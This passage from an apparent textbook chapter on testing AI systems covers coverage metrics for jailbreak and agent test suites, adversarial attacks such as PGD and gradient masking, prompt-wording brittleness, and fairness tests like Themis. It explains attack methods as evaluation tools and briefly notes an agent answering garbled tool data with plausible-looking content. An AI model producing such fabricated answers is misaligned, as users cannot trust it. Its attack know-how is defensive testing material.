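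This difference affects which prompts a tester would choose. Wei and colleagues built pools in which half the prompts were useful and the rest were rewordings or harmless requests, then used each method to select half of each pool. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts that RACC selected were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-based criteria. Random selection would have given about 50%.

The third principle is more debatable. It assumes that a suite with more successful attacks should score higher on coverage, even if all the attacks concern one kind of harm. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reject the same assumption for image classifiers.

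### What the calibration set decides

RACC derives every direction and cluster it counts from the calibration set. If that set contains no requests about self-harm, for example, no direction or cluster specifically represents self-harm, and a test suite could reach full coverage without testing it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to describe a hidden state with a few active features, are similarly limited because they cannot reliably recover a concept that is absent or very rare in their training activations. This limit therefore also applies to methods such as the one in *Less is Enough* (2026), which counts how many task-relevant sparse-autoencoder features a set of texts activates.

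Wei and colleagues measured how the calibration set affects the RACC score by calibrating on only two of ORBench's ten categories. They then scored 100-prompt suites, each drawn from two categories. Compared with a suite from the calibrated categories, the average score was 10% lower when one category was different and 25% lower when both were. A suite can therefore score fairly high without covering the calibrated categories.

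The size of the set matters too. Ten requests can define at most nine directions, and with a set that small, jailbreaks raised the score less than ordinary harmful requests did. With 20 or more requests, jailbreaks raised it more, as they should.

RACC needs access to hidden states, and Wei and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 13 billion parameters. The comparisons did not include the simple alternative of counting categories directly, which a tester could do if the prompts already have category labels.

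### Kinds of request

With a written policy, a tester can measure coverage without looking inside the model. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) takes rules from companies' usage policies and from regulations, and calculates the share for which the suite contains at least one request that would break the rule. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) uses a stricter version for customer service agents:

coverage = rules that at least K tests would violate / all rules.

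The coverage score does not count a test just because a rule is relevant to it. Nearly every task involves most of the rules, so counting such tests would give almost any suite a score close to 100%. A good suite also needs requests that the rules permit, because an agent that refuses everything never breaks a prohibition.

One test per rule can leave much of the rule untested. *AdaT²* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that may change an account only after the customer correctly provides two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. Each detail can be right or not, which gives 16 combinations. The agent should refuse in five of them and may proceed in the other 11. A test in which the customer gives no details would cover the rule but miss an agent that accepts one correct detail. Testing the boundary requires at least one test with one correct detail and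 another with two. AdaT² therefore uses single conditions and the behaviour expected under each as its test targets.

*AgenTest* (2026) turns business rules into checks on a log of what the agent did. Ordinary code checks tool inputs and the order of events, and a language model judges the conversation. *AgenTest* also checks each run against other rules for the same tools, so a test of a rule about who owns an order can reveal that the agent did not ask for confirmation.

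The instructions for writing a program can also supply the items that tests should cover. Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure how well tests of AI-generated code cover the task description given to the model. Test generation guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than test generation guided by code coverage.

All these scores depend on a complete list of rules. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) checks benchmarks of unsafe tool use by generating new unsafe cases and measuring how many get past rules derived from the benchmark. For agents that handle email, between 28% and 56% of the new cases got past the rules, depending on the model.

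### Tools and sequences of calls

Suppose a shop's agent has three tools, which look up an order, issue a refund and send an email. In the first test, the agent looks up an order, refunds it and emails the customer. In the second, the agent looks up an order and emails the customer. The two tests use all three tools, so tool coverage is 100%.

There are nine ordered pairs of consecutive calls, including a tool followed by itself. The tests cover three:

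| First call | Then look up | Then refund | Then email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | | Test 1 | Test 2 |
| Refund | | | Test 1 |
| Email | | | |

Pair coverage is therefore 33%. Two of the missing pairs are worth testing. An agent that emails before refunding may confirm a refund that then fails, and one that refunds twice in a row may pay the customer twice. But two refunds are correct if the customer returned two orders, so the log has to include the order number as well as the tool's name.

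Longer sequences of tool calls quickly become too numerous to cover. Three tools allow 243 sequences of five calls, and 20 tools allow 3.2 million. A fuzzer can use sequences as feedback without listing them all. *VeriGrey* (2026) logs each call with its inputs and uses the resulting sequence to guide its search for new tests.

To calculate a percentage, a tester needs an estimate of how many sequences are possible. *AgentAssay* borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species. If tests produce d different paths, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

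d + f₁² / (2f₂).

Suppose 20 runs produce eight distinct paths, four appearing once and two appearing twice. The estimated total is 12 paths, so coverage is 67%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 15.25 and coverage falls to 59%. The paper acknowledges that coverage can fall in this way, and Neural Coverage has the same flaw.

Coverage of *states* has no natural maximum either. In AgentAssay, a state combines the agent's position in its workflow, its stored information and its recent conversation. The tool groups similar states, then calculates coverage as 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of states observed and λ is the number expected. Fifty states give 39% coverage if λ is 100 and 86% if it is 25, so the number of states is easier to interpret than the percentage.

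### Systems with several agents

Some multi-agent systems declare which agents exist, which tools each may use and which agents can pass a request to which others. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) use these declarations to list the items that tests should cover. An airline's customer service system has 13 such items: three agents, two permitted uses of tools, four forbidden uses and four ways to pass a request from one agent to another.

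The study used GPT-4.1 mini to generate tests for ten such systems, allowing up to five attempts per item. The tests covered 45 of 65 permitted uses of tools and 31 of 41 ways to pass on a request. The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but the paper's tables support the lower totals. In one system, many of the items the tests missed were ones that the test software could not call as tools, so a better prompt would not have covered them.

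A forbidden tool call isn't covered just because no agent attempted it, so Kahani and Bagherzadeh wrote requests meant to provoke each one. The agents attempted 23 of the 248 forbidden calls, which is a count of failures, not a coverage score. For the other 225, the tests showed only that up to five tries did not provoke the call. The researchers ran each evaluation once, with simulated tools.

Covering an item does not show that the answer was right. In one test, a tool returned garbled data and the agent sometimes replied with plausible-looking content. The test still passed, because it checked only that the agent called the tool, did not crash and did not show the customer the raw error.

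*FLARE* (2026) measures coverage both within agents and between them. Many current systems are so simple that ordinary runs cover most of their basic behaviour. Even so, its fuzzer found 15 failures in which agents did not follow their instructions, five in which they omitted a tool call and four in which they spoke in the wrong order. The three other fuzzers in the comparison found none of these.

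### The code around the model

An agent also contains a *harness*, the conventional code that reads the model's output, runs tools and stores information. Code coverage works for the harness as it does for any other program. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the harness code that depends on the model's output in ten widely used open-source agents. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches, and killed 34% of the mutants. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

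Testers can run this code without calling a model. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model with prepared replies so that a test gives the same result every time. They also check the log automatically. A prepared reply can also contain something the real model rarely produces, such as a call to a tool that does not exist.

Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for harness code, and it found 122 bugs in agents, 88 of them previously unknown. On a separate collection of 250 past bugs, its tests detected 43, far more than the 2 detected by the best competing tool, but still missed 83%.

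## Testing for robustness

*Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps performing acceptably when its inputs or conditions change in a stated way. A detector that copes with rain may still fail when there is dirt on the lens. Most research concerns four kinds of change:

- worst-case small changes, where an attacker looks for the slight alteration that does the most damage;
- common corruptions, such as blur, fog or camera noise, which nobody chose in order to mislead the model;
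- shifts in the population, where each input looks normal but the mix differs from the one in the test data;
- changes of wording, where people put the same question to a language model in other words or mistype it.

A system can pass one robustness test and fail another. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, includes an ordinary network that gets 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. The same network scores 73.46% on images with common corruptions and 0% when an attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand such attacks scores 65.87% under attack and 81.84% on corrupted images.

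Neither test would detect a shift in the population. For example, the detector discussed earlier finds 98% of pedestrians in clear weather and 70% in fog. If the share of encounters in fog rises from 2% to 20%, its overall detection rate drops from 97.4% to 92.4%, although its output for each image is unchanged. Reweighting the clear-weather and fog scores by their new shares predicts this drop, but testing conditions missing from the old data, such as a different style of road crossing, requires new recordings.

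### Local robustness

A classifier f is *locally robust* at an input x within a distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the tester's chosen measure of distance. The most common is the largest change in any single feature, written ℓ∞. Another is straight-line distance, written ℓ2.

For a linear classifier, the worst change is easy to calculate. Suppose the weights are (2, −1) with no bias, so the score is 2x₁ − x₂, and the classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The input (1, 0.5) scores 1.5. If each feature may change by up to ε, the most damaging change lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε. With ε = 0.4, the score cannot fall below 0.3, so the answer stays "cat". The decision can flip only when ε is at least 0.5, where the input (0.5, 1) scores zero. In general, the limit is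 the size of the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 1.5/3. If the change is instead limited by straight-line distance, the divisor is √(2² + 1²) and the limit is about 0.67.

The same sum explains why tiny changes to an image can affect a model's output so much. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each had a weight of 1 or −1, changing every value by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 could move the score by about 92, though few people would notice the difference in the image.

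Local robustness does not require correct predictions, so a classifier that labels every input "cat" is locally robust at every input. Testers therefore report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs for which a model correctly classifies both the input and every perturbed version within distance ε.

### How an attack searches

Nobody can find the worst change to a large network with one division, so testers search for it. The standard method, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), works as follows:

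1. Start at the original image or at a random point close to it.
2. Calculate how the *loss*, the error measure used in training, would respond to a small change in each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the steps run out.

A simpler attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε. One step is enough for the linear classifier. With ε = 0.6, it moves the input from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, 1.1), which scores −0.3. Random search is much slower. The classifier labels only 1.6% of the permitted inputs "dog", so 100 random tries have about a one in five chance of finding none of them.

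A successful attack proves that the model is not locally robust at that input, but an attack can also fail when the model is not robust. Suppose the developer of the linear classifier adds a step that rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to a feature now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The classifier looks robust, but (0.4, 1.1) still scores −0.3. Researchers call this problem *gradient masking*. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were absent. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an *adaptive attack*.

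Weak attacks have made many defences look better than they were. Three networks published as defences in 2019 and 2020 now score below 0.3% on RobustBench. *Auto-ART* (2026) includes an automatic check for gradient masking, which tests whether the attack pushed the loss as high as it would go. The check flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients. This result is encouraging, but 12 cases is a small sample, and a new defence may mask gradients in a new way.

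### Standard attacks and current results

To make results comparable, RobustBench runs the same suite, AutoAttack, on every network. AutoAttack combines four attacks and leaves the tester no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Some of the attacks use gradients, and others need only the network's outputs, so masking does not stop them. RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest score that anyone has achieved. These are some of its results for CIFAR-10, in percent, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value:

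| Network | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current leader, from 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| No defence | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MeanSparse would rank first if AutoAttack were the only test. An adaptive attack that replaced MeanSparse's added step with a smooth approximation lowered its robust accuracy by 2.18 points, which dropped it from first place. The Neural ODE lost 7 points, partly because of images that an attacker had prepared on a different network. Even a good standard suite can therefore overestimate robustness, and the leader's 73.71% is an upper limit unless proven otherwise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best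 network on RobustBench reaches only 42.66%.

Networks trained to resist attacks are usually less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with undefended ones. In one threat setting, 41 CIFAR-10 networks could be matched with undefended networks of exactly the same design, and the defended networks' accuracy was 7.9 percentage points lower on average. A developer whose users have no reason to tamper with images may prefer an undefended network.

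All these scores also depend on the distance measure. *Auto-ART* reports that the worst-case gap between measures averaged 23.5 points across ten networks. Passing a test that changes each colour value by at most 8/255 is no evidence that a network can recognise a road sign with a sticker over one corner.

### Proofs and certificates

*Formal verification* tries to prove that no failure exists within ε. A simple method calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible "cat" score is above the highest possible "dog" score, the proof is complete.

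The ranges can be too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two neurons A and B both output x, and the final score is A − B + 0.15. The score is always 0.15. But a method that treats A and B separately allows A to be 0.4 while B is 0.6, so it computes a lowest score of −0.05 and cannot prove that the score is positive. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 raises the lowest computed score to 0.05 in each half, which is enough for the proof. Many verifiers split problems repeatedly this way, but in a large network the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

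Time limits therefore matter. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly contest between tools for verifying neural networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit, for instance one handwritten digit with a given ε. All the problems in a benchmark may take up to six hours in total, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so if the tools' answers differ, any tool that reports a failure has to produce the input that causes it. α,β-CROWN, which combines calculated ranges with splitting, came first of the seven tools ranked.

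Attacks and proofs work well together because an attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a proof gives a lower one. RobustBench lists a small network with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% proven robust accuracy, which leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test images that the attack didn't defeat but the proof didn't cover. However, this network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

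*Statistical certificates* suit larger networks. In *randomised smoothing*, the tester adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in straight-line distance can alter that answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies that all get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is 0.62. Using 100,000 copies would raise it only to 0.95. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to use the noise too.

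The methods differ in what a pass means:

| Method | What a pass means | Typical cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | This search found no failure within ε | Many gradient calculations |
| Formal verification | No failure exists within ε | Seconds to hours, possibly without an answer |
| Randomised smoothing | With the chosen confidence, the smoothed answer is constant within the certified distance | Thousands of runs |
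| Random changes | With the chosen confidence, random changes rarely cause a failure | About 300 runs to show a rate below 1% |

Each robustness result applies only to the inputs tested. Proving that a model is robust on 100 photographs does not prove that it is robust on the next one, so estimating how often the model will be robust on future inputs still requires a representative sample and a margin of error.

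The international standards on this subject are incomplete. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series is a technical report that gives an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 is a full standard on formal methods and allows for a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result (ISO/IEC, 2023). Part 3 covers statistical methods. Voting on its December 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has closed, but ISO/IEC still lists Part 3 as under development.

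### Corruption benchmarks

Corruption tests measure average performance, not worst-case performance. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in contrast, and compression. Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of each photograph.

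Some corruptions are harder than others, so the metric compares a network with AlexNet, an early image classifier. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate for corruption c at severity s, the *corruption error* is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mCE is the mean corruption error over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. A second metric, the *relative* corruption error, is calculated after subtracting each network's error on clean images. In an invented example, AlexNet's average error rises from 44% on clean images to 80% in fog, and a newer network's rises from 24% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, but its relative corruption error is 38/36, or 106%. It makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog raises its error by more.

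Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, against 100% for AlexNet by definition, but many networks newer than AlexNet had a worse relative score. Most of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy. The plain error rate is enough for a tester who only wants to know how often a detector will fail in fog. A tester can use the relative score to check whether a defence against fog has worked.

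The researchers also made sequences of slightly changing images. When a photograph was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. An average error rate could hide these changes, and they would matter in a car that has to track a pedestrian.

Training a model on the corruptions used in the test can easily inflate its corruption score. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, and they cite work in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. RobustBench marks one entry whose training included a type of noise also used in the test.

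### Choosing tests by their loss

Coverage is a poor guide to which tests will make a network more robust after retraining. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, use the loss instead. A test with a high loss is one that the model gets badly wrong, but some seeds produce high losses much more easily than others. Their main metric, *first-order loss* (FOL), therefore estimates how much further the loss could rise near the same seed. If x₀ is the seed, x the test input and g the gradient of the loss at x, the version for ℓ∞ is

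FOL(x) = ε Σ|gᵢ| − (x − x₀) · g.

For the linear classifier, let the loss be minus the score, so g is (−2, 1), and let ε be 0.5. At the seed (1, 0.5), FOL is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. At the worst point, (0.5, 1), it is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which is correct because the attack can go no further.

For straight-line distance, Wang and colleagues leave out the second term and use ε times the length of g. This version would give the linear classifier the same value everywhere, even at the worst point, but it is still informative for a network whose loss flattens near a peak.

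One of RobOT's strategies takes equal numbers of tests from the two ends of the FOL ranking, and another samples evenly across the range, so neither selects only the tests closest to a peak. Wang and colleagues retrained networks for four image collections on 1% to 10% of a large pool of generated tests. In all but one case, both strategies improved robustness more than the confidence measure DeepGini did.

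The RobOT paper uses first-order loss (FOL) to guide a fuzzer and compares it with ADAPT, a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage. With 20 minutes of fuzzing per collection, ADAPT produced more tests, averaging 17,864 to RobOT's 13,667. But retraining on RobOT's tests raised robustness by 51%, compared with 34% for ADAPT's.

This is good evidence that loss is a better guide than neuron coverage for this purpose, but it does not establish that the retrained networks are hard to attack. Wang and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy against FGSM and ten-step PGD, both weaker than AutoAttack. Networks retrained on images from those two attacks did noticeably worse on images from other testing tools, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy on those images was between 9% and 25%. Calculating the loss also requires the correct label, which RobOT takes from the seed.

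### Rewording, reordering and typing errors

Testers check a language model's robustness by changing its input in ways that should not change the correct answer, which is a form of metamorphic testing. The input has no natural ε to bound the size of these changes, since changing one letter may do nothing or reverse the meaning.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, for four of the models:

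| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Newer versions have since replaced both commercial models. The figures are also worse than what a typical user would see, because they reflect the most harmful change. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on the MMLU benchmark by only about 2%. Three word-level changes lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points, and letting it reason step by step before answering reduced that loss only slightly, to 2.4 points.

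Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correctness into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to changes in the wording of the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in every wording and another correctly in half of its wordings. The total variance is 0.1875, and wording accounts for 0.125 of it, or two thirds. In most of the open-weight models, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance. Each test ran only once, so this share includes any random variation between runs.

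Replacing words with synonyms appears to lower accuracy more than changing sentence structure. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU. Synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while structural changes, such as from active to passive, lowered it by 1.64. Larger models lost more, partly because the smallest had little accuracy to lose. One of these scored 25.7% before any change, about what guessing would achieve with four options.

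Paraphrasing lowered models' scores by under 2 points in Romanou and colleagues' study, while synonyms lowered them by nearly 8 in Kostić and colleagues' study. This apparent conflict probably arises because the first study rephrased the question naturally, while the second replaced individual words, including those in the answer options. One question in the second study asks for Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the right answer was changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The change removed the theory's name, so a student who knew the theory might hesitate too.

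The effect on rankings also depends on how it is measured. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU before and after swapping synonyms, and *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also reports that rankings largely held. If two similar models change places, the order changes but the correlation barely does. That swap matters to a buyer choosing between the two models, but not to one who only wants to avoid the worst models.

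Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models with 12 differently worded instructions. On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy under rule-based scoring ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rule had apparently marked many right answers as wrong because of their form.

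But the average score can stay stable even when individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right with some of the 12 instructions and wrong with others. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing turned some right answers wrong and, less often, wrong answers right. These changes partly cancel out in the average.

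### When a different answer is a fault

If changing the input changes a system's answer, that is a fault only if the right answer stayed the same and the new input still contained enough information to find it. Romanou and colleagues used this standard and judged that 99.8% of the changes they checked kept all the crucial information. Adding a quotation mark to the end of a prompt clearly meets the standard, but adding "I am a nurse" to a question about a drug may not, because a nurse could reasonably need a different answer than a patient would.

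Changing the answer options is another doubtful way to test robustness. *LANTERN* (2026) replaced a wrong option with "All of the above", and one small model's accuracy fell by about 12% on a difficult science benchmark. The originally correct option may still be correct, but the model now has to rule out a new kind of answer. The drop is therefore better evidence that the model has trouble with a harder question than that it is sensitive to wording.

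Testers can screen rewritten prompts before running the model on them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one language model to rewrite 285 prompts and two others to check each rewrite for equal meaning, preserved constraints, natural English and a real change in wording. It kept the 262 rewrites that passed every check by both judges. The paper rightly limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested, because rewrites from one model may all sound alike.

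The tester also needs to measure how often answers change when the input does not. If 3% of a chatbot's answers become wrong on a second run of the same prompt and 8% become wrong after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 5 percentage points. The same comparison helps with images. Successive camera frames of a parked car differ slightly, and a detector whose output changes between them will also appear to fail a brightness test, whether or not brightness affects it.

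## Testing for fairness

A bank's model may give the same answer regardless of how an application is worded and still refuse women more often than men. Fairness tests look for differences linked to a *protected attribute*, a personal characteristic such as sex or ethnicity that should not improperly influence decisions. The tester first has to choose a definition of fairness, and a model can pass under one definition but fail under another. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) calls this choice challenging because different measures suit different applications.

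### Four definitions and one loan model

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In A, 50 of them would repay it, and in B, 20 would. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would not repay | 5 | 8 |
| Selection rate (share approved) | 45% | 24% |
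| Precision (share of approved who would repay) | 89% | 67% |

Whether the model is fair depends on the definition:

- *Equal selection rates*, or demographic parity, means approving the same share of each group. The model fails, because B's rate is only 0.53 times A's. People who favour this measure may think that groups should share opportunities equally, or that the gap in repayment results from past injustice that a bank should not prolong.
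- *Equal error rates*, or equalized odds, means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do people who would not. The model passes. The idea is that two people who would behave the same way should run the same risk of a wrong decision.
- *Equal precision* means that approved applicants repay equally often in both groups. The model fails. On this view, an approval should be equally strong evidence about a person whichever group they belong to.
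- *Individual fairness* means that similar people get similar decisions. The table can't settle this, because it contains only totals, and somebody has to define "similar".

The ISO/IEC technical report on bias, TR 24027 (2023), also lists two weaker versions of equal error rates. *Equality of opportunity* applies only to people who should be approved, and *predictive equality* only to those who should not.

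The measures also need different data. A bank can calculate selection rates as soon as it makes its decisions, and precision once the loans have been repaid or defaulted. But it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate error rates from its ordinary records. It would have to estimate them, or approve some applicants at random and accept the losses.

### Why the measures conflict

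Let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the model's approval rate for those people, and f its approval rate for everyone else. Then

selection rate = tp + f(1 − p) and precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose that t and f are the same in both groups but p differs. The selection rates are then equal only if t = f, which means that the model is no better at picking good borrowers than random selection. Precision is equal only if f = 0, in which case the bank makes no bad loans, or t = 0, in which case it makes no good ones.

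In the loan example, improving one fairness measure worsens another. If the bank raises B's approvals to 45 to match A's, at least 25 of those loans will fail, because only 20 people in B would repay. If it instead reduces B's bad loans from 8 to 2, precision is 89% in both groups. But then a person who would not repay has a 10% chance of approval in A and 2.5% in B, and the selection ratio falls to 0.40.

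*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for models that output a probability instead of a decision. It considers three conditions. The scores must be *calibrated* in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay. The average score of people who would repay must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who would not.

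Call these two averages y and x. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who would repay. For the loan applicants, this gives

50x + 50y = 50 for A and 80x + 20y = 20 for B.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model would have to predict every repayment correctly. If the groups had the same repayment rate, the two equations would be identical and many imperfect models could satisfy them.

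These results concern exact equality, so they matter less when the groups are similar. If 48 people in B would repay instead of 20, the original model would have a selection ratio of 0.97 and a precision of 88% in B, compared with 89% in A. A tester could reasonably accept both differences.

The conflict between fairness conditions has consequences in criminal justice. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) cites an analysis of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. The analysis found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. If recorded reoffending differs between two groups, a perfectly calibrated program that makes any errors must violate one of the other fairness conditions. But that does not excuse the gap, since the records may partly reflect whom the police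 choose to arrest.

### Themis

A system can select two groups at the same rate and still treat their members differently. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, but a purple applicant with large savings would have a better chance of approval if they were green.

Their tool, Themis, looks for such cases by changing the protected attribute and nothing else. The tester supplies the program, the attributes with their permitted values, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

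1. It generates a random applicant and runs the program.
2. It changes the protected attribute to each of its other values in turn, keeps everything else the same, and runs the program again.
3. If any of the decisions differs from the original one, it counts the applicant as discriminated against.
4. It repeats this with new applicants until the margin of error for the share it has counted is small enough.

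That share is the *causal discrimination score*. The test checks a metamorphic relation, so it needs no labels. Themis also calculates a group score, which is the highest selection rate of any group minus the lowest.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models that predicted either income from census data or credit risk, including 12 produced by methods designed to prevent discrimination. One of these 12, a decision tree built to be fair to both sexes, had a group score of only 0.52% for sex, but changing sex altered its prediction for 11.27% of the generated people. The design also did not prevent discrimination by race, since changing race altered the prediction for 38.40% of the generated people.

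The scores are approximate. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal score cannot be lower than the group score, yet several of their causal estimates are lower, by up to 1.7 percentage points. The 11.27% is also a share of random combinations of attributes, not of real people. A bank that wants to know how many customers are affected should instead run Themis on its actual applicants, which the tool allows.

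### Aequitas and later generators

Random generation is inefficient when discrimination is rare, so Aequitas, which Udeshi and colleagues introduced in 2018, searches in two phases:

1. In the global phase, it generates random applicants, changes the protected attribute of each, and keeps those whose decision changes.
2. In the local phase, it slightly changes the other attributes of the applicants it kept, for instance by adding a year to their age. It then changes the protected attribute of each new applicant and again keeps those whose decision changes.

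According to the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022), the local phase of Aequitas's search relies on the hypothesis that more discriminatory inputs lie near those already found. This is plausible for a robust model, which should treat a 35-year-old and an otherwise identical 36-year-old alike. Aequitas can also retrain the model on the discriminatory inputs it finds.

Udeshi and colleagues reported that up to 70% of the inputs Aequitas generated were discriminatory, and that retraining improved their measure of fairness by up to 94%. The 70% figure shows that the search is efficient, but it is a poor measure of how many customers a model harms, because hundreds of the inputs may describe nearly the same applicant.

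Another tool imitates the model with a decision tree and generates applicants that follow the tree's different branches. Zhang and colleagues report that a method of this kind produced 3.72 times as many successful tests as Themis on 12 benchmarks. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) cites later generators, including some that follow gradients and one, Latent Imitator, that is designed to generate natural-looking people.

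### When changing one attribute is the wrong test

**A postcode can stand in for ethnicity.** Suppose a bank's model does not use ethnicity but refuses everyone from a district where most of group B lives. Changing an applicant's ethnicity alone never changes the decision, so the causal score is zero. Galhotra and colleagues describe a real case from 2016, in which Amazon's software excluded minority neighbourhoods from free same-day delivery without explicitly considering race. Comparing selection rates among real customers would reveal this pattern, but would not show whether the company had a good reason for it.

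Changing one attribute of a person in the test data may produce an implausible person. The census data include a field for family relationship, with values such as "husband". If a tester changes only the sex, the result is a female husband. The model has seen few or no examples of this, so its prediction for her is little evidence of how it treats women. The tester could also change "husband" to "wife", but must then decide whether to change income and working hours too. Galhotra and colleagues mention a tool, FairML, that changes correlated attributes together. They warn that this can hide some discrimination, though the discrimination it does find is more likely to occur in practice.

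**The attribute may be relevant.** A woman of 30 with abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test that a man with the same symptom does not. A medical chatbot that gives them the same advice would pass the swap test and could harm the woman. The tester needs a clinician to say which parts of the answer may differ and which should not. The strength of painkiller for identical broken wrists should presumably not depend on the patient's ethnicity.

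### The causal reply

*Counterfactual fairness* addresses the first two problems by changing the consequences of an attribute along with the attribute itself. The tester asks whether the decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to the other group all along. This takes four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of which attributes influence which others.
2. Use the applicant's record to estimate what is particular to this person.
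3. Change the protected attribute and recalculate everything that depends on it.
4. Run the model on both records and compare the decisions.

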